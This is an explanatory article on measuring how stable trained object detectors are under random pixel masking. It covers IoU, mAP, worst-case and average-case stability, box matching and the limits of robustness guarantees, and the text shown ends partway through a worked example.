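# Robustness of Trained Models to Small Input Perturbations: Object Detection with Masked Pixels

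## How an object detector works and how it is scored

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class, such as "dog" or "bicycle", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Cars, robots, security cameras and phones use object detectors. Like any trained model, a detector is robust to small perturbations if its output stays nearly the same when its input changes slightly and the model itself is unchanged. Blanking a few random pixels in a phone photo is one such perturbation. Judging whether the boxes should stay the same after this change requires knowing how the detector produces them and how they are scored.

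### From pixels to a list of boxes

A colour image is an array of numbers, three per pixel, which give the strength of red, green and blue, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. An image 640 pixels wide and 640 high therefore holds 640 × 640 × 3 = 1,228,800 numbers, and blanking one pixel changes at most three. Detectors generally expect an input of fixed size, so software resizes the photo and rescales its values before detection (Niżeniec, Iwanowski and Gahbler, 2026, *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics*).

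The trained model is a fixed function of that array. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Box Stability Against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization Across Environments*, write it as $f_\theta$, which maps an image $x$ to a set of predicted objects. The $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, often millions of them. To set their values, a training algorithm runs the model on images in which people have already drawn and named the correct boxes, computes how far the output is from those labels, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many passes over the data, training stops and the parameters no longer change. The same array then gives the same list of objects, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines, so if changing some pixels changes the list, the pixels are the reason.

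YOLO26 is a 2026 object detector in the widely used YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. The first layers of the network compute weighted sums over small neighbourhoods of pixels. Later layers do the same with the results of earlier ones, so each number further in depends on a wider patch of the photo. The network makes its predictions on three grids laid over the image, with cells 8, 16 and 32 pixels apart. For a 640 × 640 pixel image, that makes 80 × 80 + 40 × 40 + 20 × 20 = 8,400 cells. For each cell, the network outputs four numbers for the position and size of a box, plus one score per class. With the 80 classes of COCO (Common Objects in Context, the photo collection on which most detectors are trained and compared), that is 84 numbers per cell, or 84 × 8,400 = 705,600 for the whole image, however few objects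 it contains.

Nearly all of these candidates have scores close to zero, and the software drops every box that scores below a confidence threshold. Jocher and colleagues use a threshold of 0.25 for some of their example pictures. At that threshold, a box is dropped if its score falls from 0.26 to 0.24, so a very slight change in score can remove an object from the list.

The remaining boxes still include duplicates, because several neighbouring cells may each have proposed a box around the same dog. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes them. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box of that class that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box still left until it has processed them all. This usually leaves one box per object, but when two dogs stand close together, their boxes may overlap enough that NMS deletes the correct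 box around one of them.

Some detectors don't need this last step because they are trained differently. Duplicates arise because ordinary YOLO training rewards several cells for boxing the same object, up to ten in YOLO26. YOLO26 also has a second output branch, trained to match exactly one cell to each object, so that neighbouring cells produce low scores. This branch, which is the default, returns at most 300 finished boxes and needs no NMS. Jocher and colleagues found that using it lowers accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points on a 100-point scale. DETR, short for "detection transformer", also avoids NMS. It has a fixed number of slots, each of which yields one box or nothing, and its training pairs slots with labelled objects one to one. An app built on either kind of detector still needs a confidence threshold to decide which boxes to show.

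### Measuring overlap

NMS and the comparison of predicted boxes with correct ones both require a measure of how much two boxes overlap. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0.

Suppose the predicted box has the right size but sits too far to one side. If the width is $w$ and the shift is $d$, the height cancels out and

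$$\text{IoU} = \frac{w-d}{w+d}.$$

The same shift lowers IoU more for a small box than for a large one. A box 200 pixels wide that is shifted sideways by 10 pixels has an IoU of 190/210, about 0.90. A box 20 pixels wide scores lower even with a shift of only 4 pixels, at 16/24, about 0.67. If the small box is shifted by 10 pixels, its IoU is 10/30, about 0.33, which most scoring rules treat as a miss. A diagonal shift lowers the IoU further. A 20 by 20 box that lands 4 pixels too far right and 4 too low has an IoU of 256/544, about 0.47.

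Wang and Yang (2021), in *A Normalized Gaussian Wasserstein Distance for Tiny Object Detection*, argue for replacing IoU when objects are tiny because of this sensitivity to displacement. *EFLNet* (2023), a paper on finding small targets in infrared images, gives an example in which the same displacement lowers the IoU of a tiny target from 0.47 to 0.08 and that of a normal-sized object from 0.80 to 0.51.

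Geometry only partly explains why small objects are fragile. An object 20 pixels wide spans two and a half cells of YOLO26's finest grid, so few candidates are well placed to detect it. An object smaller than 8 pixels may contain no cell centre, and under the older YOLO training rule such an object contributed nothing to training. YOLO26 avoids this by treating the object as 16 pixels across when it picks the cells to reward. In a trial on the preceding model, this change raised accuracy on small objects modestly, from 29.0 to 29.6.

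### Precision, recall and mAP

A detector's overall score has to penalise both false alarms and missed objects. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects that it finds. A box is correct, or a "true positive", if its IoU with a labelled object of the same class reaches a chosen threshold and no higher-scoring box has already been matched to that object.

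In an invented example, a photo contains three cups and the detector returns four boxes. Box A is the 200-pixel box from above with its 10-pixel shift, and box C is the 20-pixel box with its 4-pixel shift. Box B surrounds a shadow. Box D is a second, looser box on the first cup that NMS did not remove. No box marks the third cup. The table lists the boxes from most to least confident and uses an IoU threshold of 0.5.

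| Box | Confidence | IoU with nearest cup | Right? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.905 | yes | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| B | 0.80 | 0 | no | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.667 | yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.60 | no, duplicate | 2/4 | 2/3 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) explains that dips in the curve are filled in before the area is measured, by giving each level of recall the highest precision found at that level or any higher one. In the example, precision is 1 up to a recall of 1/3, then 2/3 up to a recall of 2/3, and then 0, because the detector never finds the third cup. The area is 1/3 + 2/9 = 5/9, or about 0.56.

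That figure depends on the threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.70, box C becomes a false alarm and the AP falls to 1/3. At 0.95, box A fails too and the AP is 0. The COCO rules average the AP over ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Box C passes the first four and box A the first nine, so the average is (4 × 5/9 + 5 × 1/3 + 0) / 10, or about 0.39. According to *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018), COCO's official procedure reads the curve at 101 evenly spaced levels of recall. This barely changes the result here. Averaging over all classes as well gives mean average precision (mAP), which people usually quote out of 100. The older PASCAL VOC competition used only the 0.5 threshold, so the same four boxes would score 56 under its rules and 39 under COCO's.

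mAP leaves out some things that a user would notice. Delete box D and the AP in the example does not move. Halve all four confidence scores and it does not move either, since only their order counts, yet an app that shows boxes above 0.5 would now show none. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) lists this among the measure's defects: AP gives no guidance on where to set the confidence threshold. And mAP needs labels, which an ordinary phone photo does not have.

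The best fast detectors now score around 60 on COCO. *RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025) reports 60.1 for its 2x-large model, and 78.5 if a loose IoU of 0.5 is enough, so a good part of the shortfall comes from boxes that are roughly right but not tight. The same model scores 43.2 on small objects, 64.9 on medium ones and 76.2 on large ones. COCO defines small objects as those with an area under 32 × 32 pixels and large ones as those with an area over 96 × 96 (*Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms*).

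The steps after the network also affect a detector's score. When Robinson and colleagues re-ran the medium-sized YOLOv8, it scored 49.3, compared with the 50.2 its makers had published. Robinson and colleagues suspect that the makers had applied NMS differently in scoring than in use. Comparisons of a detector's output before and after a change to the image should therefore keep the settings for these steps fixed.

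### Training data, test data and new data

Developers split their labelled images into separate sets. According to Niżeniec and colleagues, they use the training set to adjust the model's parameters, the validation set to choose the best version of the model, and the test set only for the final evaluation. COCO's 2017 edition has about 118,000 images for training, 5,000 for validation and 20,000 for testing.

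Testing on separate images matters because a model can do well on its training images by fitting quirks that new images don't share. The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's average error on its training data and on new data from the same source. Researchers can prove an upper bound on this gap under stated assumptions.

In practice, detector papers commonly report COCO results on the validation set, which developers also use to tune their settings. Robinson and colleagues argue that D-FINE, a descendant of DETR, has overfitted to COCO in this way. Their own figures support a milder version of this claim. The medium D-FINE leads the older RT-DETR by 55.0 to 49.0 on COCO, but only by 60.6 to 59.6 on a benchmark of 100 other datasets. On that benchmark, RT-DETR leads only at the loose IoU threshold of 0.5, by 0.2.

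Distribution shift is a difference between the kind of data a model was trained on and the kind it is used on. Yang and colleagues measured how well one detector trained on COCO found vehicles in ten datasets. It scored 34.2 on COCO's own images, 28.0 on photos taken in poor light and 25.2 on the worst of the ten. But it scored 41.2 on KITTI, a set of street scenes filmed from a car, so a shift can also lead to easier pictures. A detector's score on one dataset is therefore an unreliable guide to how it will do on another, including someone's phone photos.

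### Detectors in use in 2026

Older two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that might contain an object, then classify each one. Researchers still use them for comparison. Where speed matters, most people use single-stage detectors, especially the YOLO family. Ultralytics, which developed several YOLO versions, released YOLO26 in January 2026 and recommends it for new projects while its successor, YOLO27, is in development. YOLO26 comes in five sizes, with 2.4 to 55.7 million parameters and mAP from 40.9 to 57.5, and can be converted to Core ML and TensorFlow Lite, formats that phones can run.

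The main alternatives, RT-DETR, D-FINE and RF-DETR, are based on DETR and do not need NMS. Newer designs include *GTR* (2026), whose four sizes score between 53.6 and 59.4.

All of these work from a fixed list of classes. Open-vocabulary detectors such as Grounding DINO, YOLO-World and YOLOE-26 look for whatever a text prompt describes, as can general vision-language models. In December 2026 Ultralytics launched a vision-language model just for detection, which it claims runs up to 12 times faster than the leading general-purpose models (press release in IT Business Net, *Ultralytics Launches Its Own Vision-Language Models*, 2026). The wording of the prompt is a second input to detectors of this type, so a test that alters only the pixels has to keep it constant.

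## What it means for a prediction to be stable

Stability is easier to define for an image classifier than for a detector, because a classifier returns one label per image. Let $h(x)$ be the label that a trained classifier gives to an image $x$, and let $x'$ be a changed copy of that image. Researchers use a worst-case and an average-case definition of stability, and a prediction can be stable under one but not the other.

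### Worst case and average case

In the worst-case definition, a prediction is stable up to distance $r$ if

$$h(x') = h(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\| \le r.$$

A single $x'$ with a different label is enough to break it. The average-case definition needs a recipe for changing the image at random and a tolerance $q$. The prediction is stable if

$$\Pr\big[h(x') \ne h(x)\big] \le q.$$

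Random pixel masking replaces each pixel, independently and with a fixed probability $p$ (the masking rate), with a set fill value such as black. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, interprets the probability that the output stays the same as a long-run frequency. If the same photo is masked many times, the share of trials in which the output stays the same is the photo's stability rate.

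The definitions can give very different results for the same prediction. Suppose a classifier's label for a 640 × 640 photo changes only if ten particular pixels all turn black. Masking at $p = 0.01$ blackens about 4,096 of the 409,600 pixels, but the probability that it blackens all ten is only $0.01^{10} = 10^{-20}$. The prediction is therefore extremely stable on average, even though masking just those ten pixels would change it.

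A prediction can also be stable in the worst case but not on average. A classifier might keep its label under every possible change to 100 pixels but change it when masking blackens 4,096. Worst-case stability guarantees average-case stability only if the random changes stay within the distance $r$, so *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) assigns zero probability to changes outside that distance.

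Zhao argues that the average-case version is more useful where nobody is trying to fool the model. However, *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) points out that no finite number of trials can verify it. If the true chance of a label change is 0.001, there is about a 37% chance that 1,000 random masks will produce no change. A tester can only estimate the stability rate, with some stated level of confidence.

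A stability rate averaged over many photos also doesn't show how the failures are distributed among them. A mean rate of 0.99 across 1,000 photos could mean that every photo fails under 1% of masks, or that ten photos fail under all masks and the rest under none.

### What counts as small

Both definitions depend on how one measures the size of a change. The table compares four changes to an invented photo of 640 × 640 pixels in which all 1,228,800 colour values are 128, a uniform mid-grey. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the values.

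| Change | Pixels changed | Largest change to any value | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacken one pixel | 1 | 128 | 222 |
| Blacken 1% of pixels | 4,096 | 128 | 14,189 |
| Brighten every value by 2 | 409,600 | 2 | 2,217 |
| Brighten every value by 13 | 409,600 | 13 | 14,411 |

A uniformly mid-grey photo could be changed by blackening one pixel, blackening 1% of its pixels, or brightening the whole photo by 13. Blackening one pixel is the smallest of these changes by pixel count and by Euclidean distance, but it ties with blackening 1% of the pixels for the largest change to any single value. Blackening 1% of the pixels and brightening the whole photo are almost equal in Euclidean distance, though the results look very different. The fill value also matters, because masking with mid-grey instead of black would leave this photo unchanged.

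*Adversarial Ink* (Beerens and Higham, 2023) searched for small changes that make a network misclassify handwritten digits. An existing attack that keeps the Euclidean distance small made the network classify a 7 as an 8, but it smudged the blank background. The paper then measured each pixel's change relative to its original value, so that blank pixels, with a value of 0, could not change. The network still classified the 7 as an 8, and the background stayed clean. Minimising only the largest relative change worked less well. Altering more ink by the same percentage does not increase that measure, so the attack left large, obvious patches of grey.

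*Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2026) combines two measures to test detectors that find screws for a robot that refurbishes laptops. It multiplies the share of pixels affected by the strength of the colour change. For random masking, the share of pixels changed is the natural measure because the masking rate controls it directly, while the Euclidean distance also depends on the photo and the fill value.

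### How far the output can move

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function's output can change. A score $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if, for every pair of images,

$$|f(x') - f(x)| \le L\,\|x'-x\|.$$

Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, show how this leads to a guarantee. Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels according to whether a score is above or below zero, and the score for $x$ is $s$ away from zero. To change the label, the score has to move by at least $s$, which requires changing the image by at least $s/L$. A proof of this kind for a particular prediction is called a certificate.

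The same reasoning applies to the score of a single candidate box. Suppose the score is 0.80, the reporting threshold is 0.25, and $L$ is 0.0001 per unit of Euclidean distance (all invented numbers). The score then stays above the threshold for any change to the image smaller than (0.80 − 0.25)/0.0001 = 5,500. In the grey photo, blackening any 615 pixels is a change below this limit.

A useful $L$ is hard to find. The simple method is to bound how much each layer of the network can magnify a difference, then multiply the bounds. If each of 20 layers can at most double a difference, the product is over a million, even if the network never magnifies differences between real photos by nearly that much. Petersen and Zech note that such products grow exponentially with depth and may be far too pessimistic. A local Lipschitz constant, which only has to hold within some distance $R$ of the photo,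 can be much smaller. The guaranteed distance is then $s$ divided by the local constant, or $R$ if $R$ is smaller.

The condition number is a relative version of the same idea. Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Low-Rank Training via Approximate Orthonormal Constraints*, define it at $x$ as

$$\text{cond}(f;x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0}\ \sup_{0<\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon\|x\|} \frac{\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\| / \|f(x)\|}{\|\delta\| / \|x\|}.$$

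A network's sensitivity to perturbations can be measured as the largest percentage change in its output per percentage change in its input, for very small changes. *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* (Maheshwari, Malaya and colleagues, 2023) calculated this ratio on 16,500 photos for two older image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-19. The changes to the photos came from DeepFool, an algorithm that searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted label. The ratio averaged about 100 for AlexNet and 117 for VGG-19, with maximums of about 651 and 825.

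Condition numbers this large give no useful guarantee about pixel masking. Blackening a random share $p$ of the pixels changes a photo by about $\sqrt{p}$ of its Euclidean length, or 10% when 1% of the pixels are masked. With a condition number of 100, the output could then change by up to 1,000%. The formula is also meant for very small changes, so it may not apply to a change of 10%.

The condition number might still help identify the more vulnerable photos. For 1,000 digits that their network classified correctly, Beerens and Higham compared each digit's condition number with the size of the smallest successful attack they found. With Euclidean distance, the correlation was −0.52. Digits with higher condition numbers tended to be easier to attack, but a straight-line fit would explain only about a quarter of the variation. With relative changes to each pixel, the correlations for two kinds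 of attack were weaker, at −0.33 and −0.34. Beerens and Higham suggest that the changes were larger in this case, which makes a measure based on tiny changes less accurate. Another likely reason is that the condition number leaves out the margin $s$. A digit that the network only just classifies correctly is easy to flip even if the score changes slowly.

### From one label to a list of boxes

A detector returns a list of boxes, and masking can change the list's length. Requiring the lists for the original and masked photos to be identical would be far too strict, since almost any mask will shift some box by a fraction of a pixel. So a test has to match the boxes in one list to those in the other.

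Each box should have at most one partner, because otherwise one surviving box could count as a match for two. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total IoU. According to *JRDB* (2019), a benchmark for how robots perceive people, popular detection benchmarks use a simpler greedy method. In its basic form, greedy matching pairs the two boxes with the highest IoU, then the next best pair among those left, and so on.

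Greedy matching can report changes that did not happen. Suppose two bottles have boxes of equal height, each 100 pixels wide, with left edges at 100 and 139. After masking, the left edges are at 75 and 118. Greedy matching first pairs the old box at 100 with the new one at 118, because their IoU of 0.69 is the highest. The remaining two boxes have an IoU of only 0.22, below the usual minimum of 0.5 for a match, so the test reports one lost box and one new one. The Hungarian algorithm pairs left with left and right with right, at 0.60 and 0.65, and reports two boxes that moved. However, *Hierarchical Neural Collapse Detection Transformer for Class Incremental Object Detection* (2025) warns, in the context of training, that a minor change in the matching costs can rearrange the algorithm's pairs considerably. In a crowded photo, some apparent movement may therefore come from the pairing.

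Once the boxes in the original and masked photos are matched, the test can count each kind of change. An unmatched box in the original photo is lost, and an unmatched box in the masked photo is new. A matched pair with different classes is a class change. Movement is one minus the IoU of the two matched boxes. The matching should ignore class, or a box that changes from "dog" to "cat" will count as one lost box and one new one.

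Counting each type of failure separately helps an engineer see which problem to fix, because an overall failure rate combines them. For example, Isaku and colleagues searched for small colour changes that would make three screw detectors fail. For two of the detectors, the most common failure was a wrong class, with about 7.2 and 5.7 cases per 40 altered copies of an image. For the third, it was a misplaced box, with about 2.7 cases per 40.

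However, their measure can miss movement because it only compares each predicted box's IoU with the human-labelled box before and after the change. If a 200-pixel-wide box jumps from 10 pixels left of the correct position to 10 pixels right of it, its IoU with the label is 0.90 both times, so the measured movement is zero. The IoU between the two predicted boxes is 180/220, or 0.82, which reveals the jump and can be calculated without a label.

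The optimal sub-pattern assignment (OSPA) distance, which JRDB uses alongside average precision, combines all the differences between two sets of boxes into one number. It averages the distances between matched boxes, counting a fixed penalty for each unmatched box. If the distance is one minus IoU and the penalty is 1, the result is 0.25 both when one of four boxes disappears and the others are unchanged, and when all four remain with an IoU of 0.75. A phone user would notice the missing object but probably not the slightly shifted boxes, so counting missing and shifted boxes separately is more informative.

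For a stability rate, the test still needs a yes-or-no criterion. A reasonable one is that no box is lost or new, no class changes, and every pair of partners has an IoU of at least 0.5. With $N$ masked copies $x'_1, \dots, x'_N$ of a photo, the estimated stability rate is

$$\hat{S}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : \text{the boxes for } x'_i \text{ and } x \text{ meet the criterion}\,\}.$$

Raising the minimum IoU to 0.9 would make the test much harder for small objects to pass, since the same shift lowers a small box's IoU more. Crowded photos also score lower. If each of ten detections in a photo independently stays stable under 99% of masks, all ten stay stable under only about 90%, so the rate per object is also worth reporting.

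For images with one object, *VerifIoU* (2024) measures stability by the lowest IoU between the predicted and true boxes over all allowed changes. Yang and colleagues match boxes after perturbing the detector's internal features rather than the input image.

### Cases that strain the definition

Suppose an app reports only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5, and masking lowers one box's confidence from 0.51 to 0.49. The box disappears, so the test counts it as lost. Another box falls from 0.99 to 0.51 and counts as stable, although its confidence dropped 24 times as far. *LexiDet-OVD* (Thakur and Singhal, 2026) gives a real example in which the wording of the prompt changed instead of the pixels. The detector OWL-ViT drew the same box around a person at a food truck for the prompts "human" and "person", but with confidences of 0.087 and 0.199. At a threshold of 0.10, only "person" produced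 a detection.

Counting the box as lost is still right for measuring what the app's user sees. But the test should also save the detector's output below the threshold, to show whether the box disappeared entirely or only lost enough confidence to be filtered out. For boxes that stay in the list, Isaku and colleagues treated a confidence change of more than 0.05 as a violation. In one of their detectors, 17.8% of the altered images that caused no outright failure still had unstable confidence, compared with about 1% in their most stable detector.

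Merged boxes are harder to count consistently. For example, two dogs sit side by side in boxes of 100 × 100 pixels that just touch, and after masking the detector returns one 200 × 100 box around both. This box has an IoU of exactly 0.5 with each original, so one-to-one matching pairs it with one dog and counts the other as lost. If the original boxes are 10 pixels apart, the merged box is 210 pixels wide and its IoU with each original falls to 0.48. This is below the matching threshold, so the test counts two lost boxes and a new one, even though the detector has made the same mistake.

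*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) allows one predicted box to match several objects. Here, that would hide the change when the boxes for two touching dogs merge into one. An app that counts dogs would then give the wrong count, but the prediction would still appear stable. It is better to keep the one-to-one rule and flag any new box that covers most of two old ones.

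If the detector finds nothing either before or after masking, the OSPA distance between the two empty lists is zero by definition and the stability rate is 1, but the share of original boxes that survive is undefined (0/0). These photos belong in a separate group because including them would raise the score of a detector that finds nothing. They are still informative, since masking may cause a false detection where there was none before.

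The same problem affects individual objects. Thakur and Singhal tested the detector YOLO-World-v2 on photos from LVIS, a collection with many rare classes. For pairs of equivalent prompts, the detector either found an object with both or missed it with both 89.9% of the time. Excluding the objects it missed with both prompts lowered this agreement to 73.9%. That correction isn't possible for an unlabelled phone photo, because the output doesn't show which objects the detector missed both times.

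### Stability, accuracy, calibration and the generalisation gap

A prediction can be stable and still be wrong every time. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Tung, Goel and colleagues, 2022) measures a detector's consistency from one video frame to the next as the share of objects present in both frames that it either finds twice or misses twice. A detector that never finds anything is therefore 100% consistent, despite being 0% accurate. If there are two people and a detector finds only the left one in the first frame and only the right one in the second, it is 50% accurate but 0% consistent. Consistency ranged from 83.2% to 97.1% across the detectors and videos tested. Processing the images first, for example by compressing them, raised consistency by up to 5.1% without reducing accuracy.

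Some definitions of robustness mix stability with correctness. *Get Global Guarantees* counts a changed image as a failure if the model labels it incorrectly, while Zhao's definition counts it as a failure if the model's label differs from the one it gave the original image. If a model calls a cat a dog in the original image and under every mask, the failure rate is 100% by the first definition and 0% by Zhao's. Only Zhao's definition works on photos without ground-truth labels.

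A detector is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the boxes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. A calibrated detector can still be unstable under masking. For example, its confidence in a box could jump between 0.4 and 0.8 depending on which pixels are missing. The detector would be perfectly calibrated if it were right 40% of the time when it reported 0.4 and 80% of the time when it reported 0.8, but at a threshold of 0.5 the box would appear and disappear as the mask changed. A confidence of 0.95 also doesn't mean that the box will still be detected under 95% of masks.

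A low generalisation gap does not imply stability either. For example, a classifier could output "cat" if the sum of all the colour values is even and "dog" if it is odd. It would be wrong about half the time on both training photos and new ones, so its gap would be close to zero, but changing one colour value by 1 would flip its output.

A network that is stable on its training photos can also have a large gap between its training error and its error on new images. Petersen and Zech prove that for any finite set of images with two labels, some network classifies every image correctly and keeps each label under any change smaller than half the distance between the closest two images with different labels. The construction does not depend on what the labels mean, so it would work even if they were assigned by coin toss. The network would then be correct and stable on every training image but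 wrong on about half of all new images labelled the same way.

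## Why a good model should be stable, and where the argument fails

A model can be stable and wrong, yet most people would still expect a good detector to be stable. The usual argument for this is short:

1. A slight change to a photo does not change the right answer.
2. A good model gives the right answer for both the original photo and the changed one.
3. Therefore, a good model gives the same answer for both.

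Let $c(x)$ be the right label for image $x$, $h(x)$ the model's label, and $x'$ a slightly perturbed copy of $x$. The argument is that $h(x) = c(x) = c(x') = h(x')$. This argument is valid, so its conclusion can be false only if one of its assumptions is false.

Conversely, if the right answer has not changed but the model's answer has, the model was wrong at least once. If a detector reports a bicycle in a photo but no longer reports it after masking that leaves the object plainly visible, one of the two outputs is wrong. We can know this without a label, but we can't tell from the outputs alone which one is wrong.

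If masking doesn't change the correct label, a classifier that changes its prediction must be wrong on the original, the masked copy, or both. The share of predictions that change therefore cannot exceed the error rate on the originals plus the error rate on the masked copies. If 12% of predictions change, at least one of these error rates is 6% or more. If the error rate on the originals is 5%, the error rate on the masked copies is at least 7%.

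The argument needs more care for detectors, because many slightly different boxes count as correct. At the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, a box can be shifted left or right by up to a third of its width. Two boxes shifted this far in opposite directions are both correct but have an IoU of only 0.2 with each other. If masking moves a box this much, the boxes before and after masking may both be correct at that threshold. However, at least one of them must have an IoU below 0.75 with the true box, because two boxes that both reach 0.75 always have an IoU of at least 0.5 with each other.

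Where labels are available, three quantities are worth separating. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, defines them for classifiers as the accuracy on original inputs ($A$), the accuracy on changed inputs ($\tilde A$) and the share of predictions that stay the same ($A^*$). The two accuracies can differ only because of inputs whose prediction changed, so

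$$|\tilde A - A| \le 1 - A^*.$$

If masking leaves 98% of a model's predictions unchanged, its accuracy on masked photos is within 2 percentage points of its accuracy on the originals, whether the original accuracy is 95% or 30%.

Liu also gives an exact formula, equivalent to $\tilde A = A A^* + (1-A)(1-A^*)$, for any number of classes, provided that the labels and the predictions are both evenly distributed among them. But the formula holds only if there are just two classes, since with three or more a wrong label can change to another wrong label. It also requires wrong predictions to be exactly as likely to change as right ones, which is doubtful, because a model is often unsure about the images it gets wrong. With $A$ and $A^*$ both at 0.9, the formula gives 0.82, but the true value could be anywhere from 0.80 to 1.

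### When a small change alters the right answer

Masking can erase a distant object that is only a few pixels wide. At masking rate $p$, the probability of hiding all $k$ pixels of an object is $p^k$.

| Object size in pixels | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 × 2 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 16 |
| 3 × 3 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in a billion | 1 in 512 |

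An object can also become unrecognisable before all of its pixels are masked. At $p = 0.1$, a 3 × 3 object loses more than half of its pixels about once in 1,100 masks. Sometimes the correct answer depends on a single pixel. If the lit lamp of a distant traffic light fills one pixel, masking at $p = 0.01$ hides it once in 100 masks, and nobody could tell from the masked photo whether the light was red or green.

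Suppose a mask erases a distant cyclist and the detector reports nothing there. Whether that is an error depends on which label counts as correct. Under one of Liu's definitions, it is the label of the original input, so the detector is wrong because the cyclist is still on the road. Another definition uses the right label for the changed input, which makes the detector right, since the masked photo no longer shows a cyclist. A stability test counts the lost box either way, so it should record how much of each lost object the mask covered and not count erased objects against the detector.

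At low masking rates this will rarely matter, since only objects of one or two pixels are at much risk and detectors seldom find those anyway. The assumption that the right answer stays the same is much less safe when someone chooses the change. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that in any photo collection with small objects, a change of small Euclidean distance can cover one up. In one of their examples, a pineapple replaces a goldfinch, while random noise of the same Euclidean distance is imperceptible. A model that kept its label under every change of that size would still call the pineapple a goldfinch.

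A better measure of distance would solve this problem if it always placed images with the same correct label closer together than images with different labels. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task. Anyone who had one could classify every new image perfectly by keeping a single labelled example of each class and choosing the nearest.

They also tested what happens when a model is robust to changes that are too large. They used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and wrote a program that looks for the smallest change that turns one digit into another. They showed the altered digits to 40 people. When the program could change any pixels by any amount, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit for 55 of the 100 images. In these cases the program changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. The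 labels from a network with no special training for robustness matched the people's new labels 80% of the time. The labels from five networks designed to be robust matched only 27% to 58% of the time, although all six networks scored 99% on unaltered digits.

The developers of one network had proved that it would label at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 digits that the program had altered within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the people's only 63% of the time. On 50 digits that one of the researchers had altered by hand, its label matched the people's 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it depends on the assumption that the right label never changes within the limit.

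Ordinary testing can miss this kind of excessive stability. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels, which helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and survives large changes, but is probably a poor guide to handwritten 8s in general. A network can rely on such a feature and still score well on MNIST's own test images. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to the training images, the robust networks agreed with people more often, but those trained to withstand large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

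Networks with no robustness training can also ignore changes that matter. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built an image classifier that can run backwards. It turns a photo into 1,000 class scores and many other numbers that the classification doesn't use, and it can rebuild the photo from the full set. They combined the class scores from one photo with the unused numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photo, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 class probabilities as the first. The network's error rate on ordinary photos was 29.5%, similar to that of standard networks at the time. A search for such images produced nearly the same effect in ResNet-152, a widely used classifier.

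These changes were not small, so they don't contradict the assumption that slight changes don't alter the right answer. But they show that an unchanged output can be wrong. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this failure partly to the usual training objective, which doesn't reward a network for using every relevant feature once a few are enough to separate the classes.

Even human judgement can't be stable under every small change. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) proves that for any way of sorting all possible $n \times n$ images into classes, including a person's, changing a number of pixels proportional to $n$ is enough to change the class of most images in every class but one. A model therefore shouldn't be expected to be stable under all changes of that size. It is more reasonable to expect stability under most random masks at a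 low rate, because a random mask is very unlikely to turn one object into another.

### High test accuracy without stability

The argument also assumes that a good model is right on the changed photo. If "good" means accurate on a standard test set, the assumption may be false, because the test set contains hardly any images like the changed one.

Song and colleagues (2017) give an example in *PixelDefend* using CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photos in ten classes. Their ResNet classifier was right on 92.0% of the test photos. When they shifted every colour value by a random whole number between −8 and 8, a barely visible change, it was still right on 87.3%. They also trained a second network, PixelCNN, to estimate how probable an image is, based on the training photos. With a suitable cut-off, PixelCNN classed only 175 of the 10,000 clean test photos as improbable, but 9,874 of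 the noisy ones.

They then defined a new classifier that gives the ResNet's answer when PixelCNN finds the image probable and a random label otherwise. Random labels are right 10% of the time, so its expected accuracies are

$$\text{clean: } 0.920 \times 0.9825 + 0.10 \times 0.0175 \approx 90.6\%,$$

$$\text{noisy: } 0.873 \times 0.0126 + 0.10 \times 0.9874 \approx 11.0\%.$$

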